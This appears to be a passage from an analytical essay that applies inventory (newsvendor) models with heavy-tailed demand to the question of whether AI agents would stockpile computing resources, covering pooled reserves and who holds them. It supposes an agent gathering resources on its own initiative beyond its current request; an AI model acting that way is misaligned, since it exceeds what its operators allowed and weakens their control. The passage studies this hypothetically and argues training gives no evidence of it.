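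Das and colleagues show that Scarf's stock is also the best one for a particular heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. They extend the result to cases where other facts about demand are known, and show that when shortages are very costly, planning for the worst case amounts to planning for a roughly Pareto tail. In their simulations, when they mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or similar distribution, the cautious stock did better than the one designed for the original distribution. This supports the reply, since a stream of ordinary requests with a few ambitious ones might be distributed in a similar way.

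A heavier tail doesn't always mean that a cautious seller should stock more, though. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) considers a seller who faces an average demand of 1 and a penalty ten times as large for a missing item as for an unsold one. As the seller allows for heavier tails, the best stock first rises and then falls back towards average demand.

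### Sharing a reserve

AI systems often handle many requests at once, and these can draw on the same stock of resources. Large demands from some users then offset small ones from others. The table shows the stock at a ratio of 1/1,000 for one request and for 100 independent requests that share it.

| | One request | 100 requests, total | 100 requests, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential demand | 6.9 | 134 | 1.3 |
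| Pareto demand | 33 | About 820 | 8.2 |

Sharing reduces the stock per request in both cases, but it helps less with Pareto demand, because one very large request can still exceed what all the others leave unused. The reduction also depends on the demands being independent. If all 100 users needed more computing power on the same day, for example because of a new epidemic, the shared reserve would have to be 100 times the reserve for a single request.

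Ambitious requests also become predictable at a large enough scale, even if any one agent rarely receives them. Suppose an AI company receives a million requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 needs an extra unit of computing power. The company can expect about 1,000 such requests every day, and if they arrive independently, 1,100 units will be enough on all but about one day in 1,000.

Shared reserves therefore reduce the total that agents and companies need to hold, but they put more of it under one holder's control. A hundred agents with Pareto demand would hold about 3,300 units in total if each kept its own reserve. A single operator pooling their reserves would need only about 820 units, all under its control.

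### Whose forecast it is

These calculations add up the value of future requests, so they don't apply to an agent that cares only about its current request, such as correcting a letter. But such an agent may still need to prepare if its request takes a long time. An agent that has five years to grow a company can't know everything the later stages will require, so it may want reserves for the same reasons as an agent that expects many users.

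An agent that wants all future requests to succeed has a reason to gather resources in advance. That reason is stronger if the agent wants to be the one that fulfils them. If it doesn't mind who fulfils them, it has no reason to duplicate a reserve that someone else already holds.

The company that runs the agent may hold such a reserve. It earns money from future requests, so it has its own reason to build data centres before it knows exactly what customers will ask. If it then gives each agent whatever computing power the request needs, the agent is in the same position as one that can get resources immediately. Suppose the company's reserve covers 999 in 1,000 ambitious requests. The chance that the next request is ambitious and not covered falls to one in a million. If such a request is worth 1,000, a reserve of the agent's own would add 0.001 on average, which is less than a c of 0.01.

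The company could also tell the agent to prepare, for example by buying enough computing power for the coming month. The current request would then be to gather resources, and the company could set a budget and check what the agent bought. That is quite different from an agent that corrects letters and builds up a reserve on its own initiative.

An agent would gather resources in advance because a later request might be ambitious only if it cared about requests beyond its current one, expected to lose a lot by waiting, and expected nobody else to supply what it needed. Kreps's theorem and the newsvendor rule describe what such an agent would do, but they provide no evidence that training produces one.
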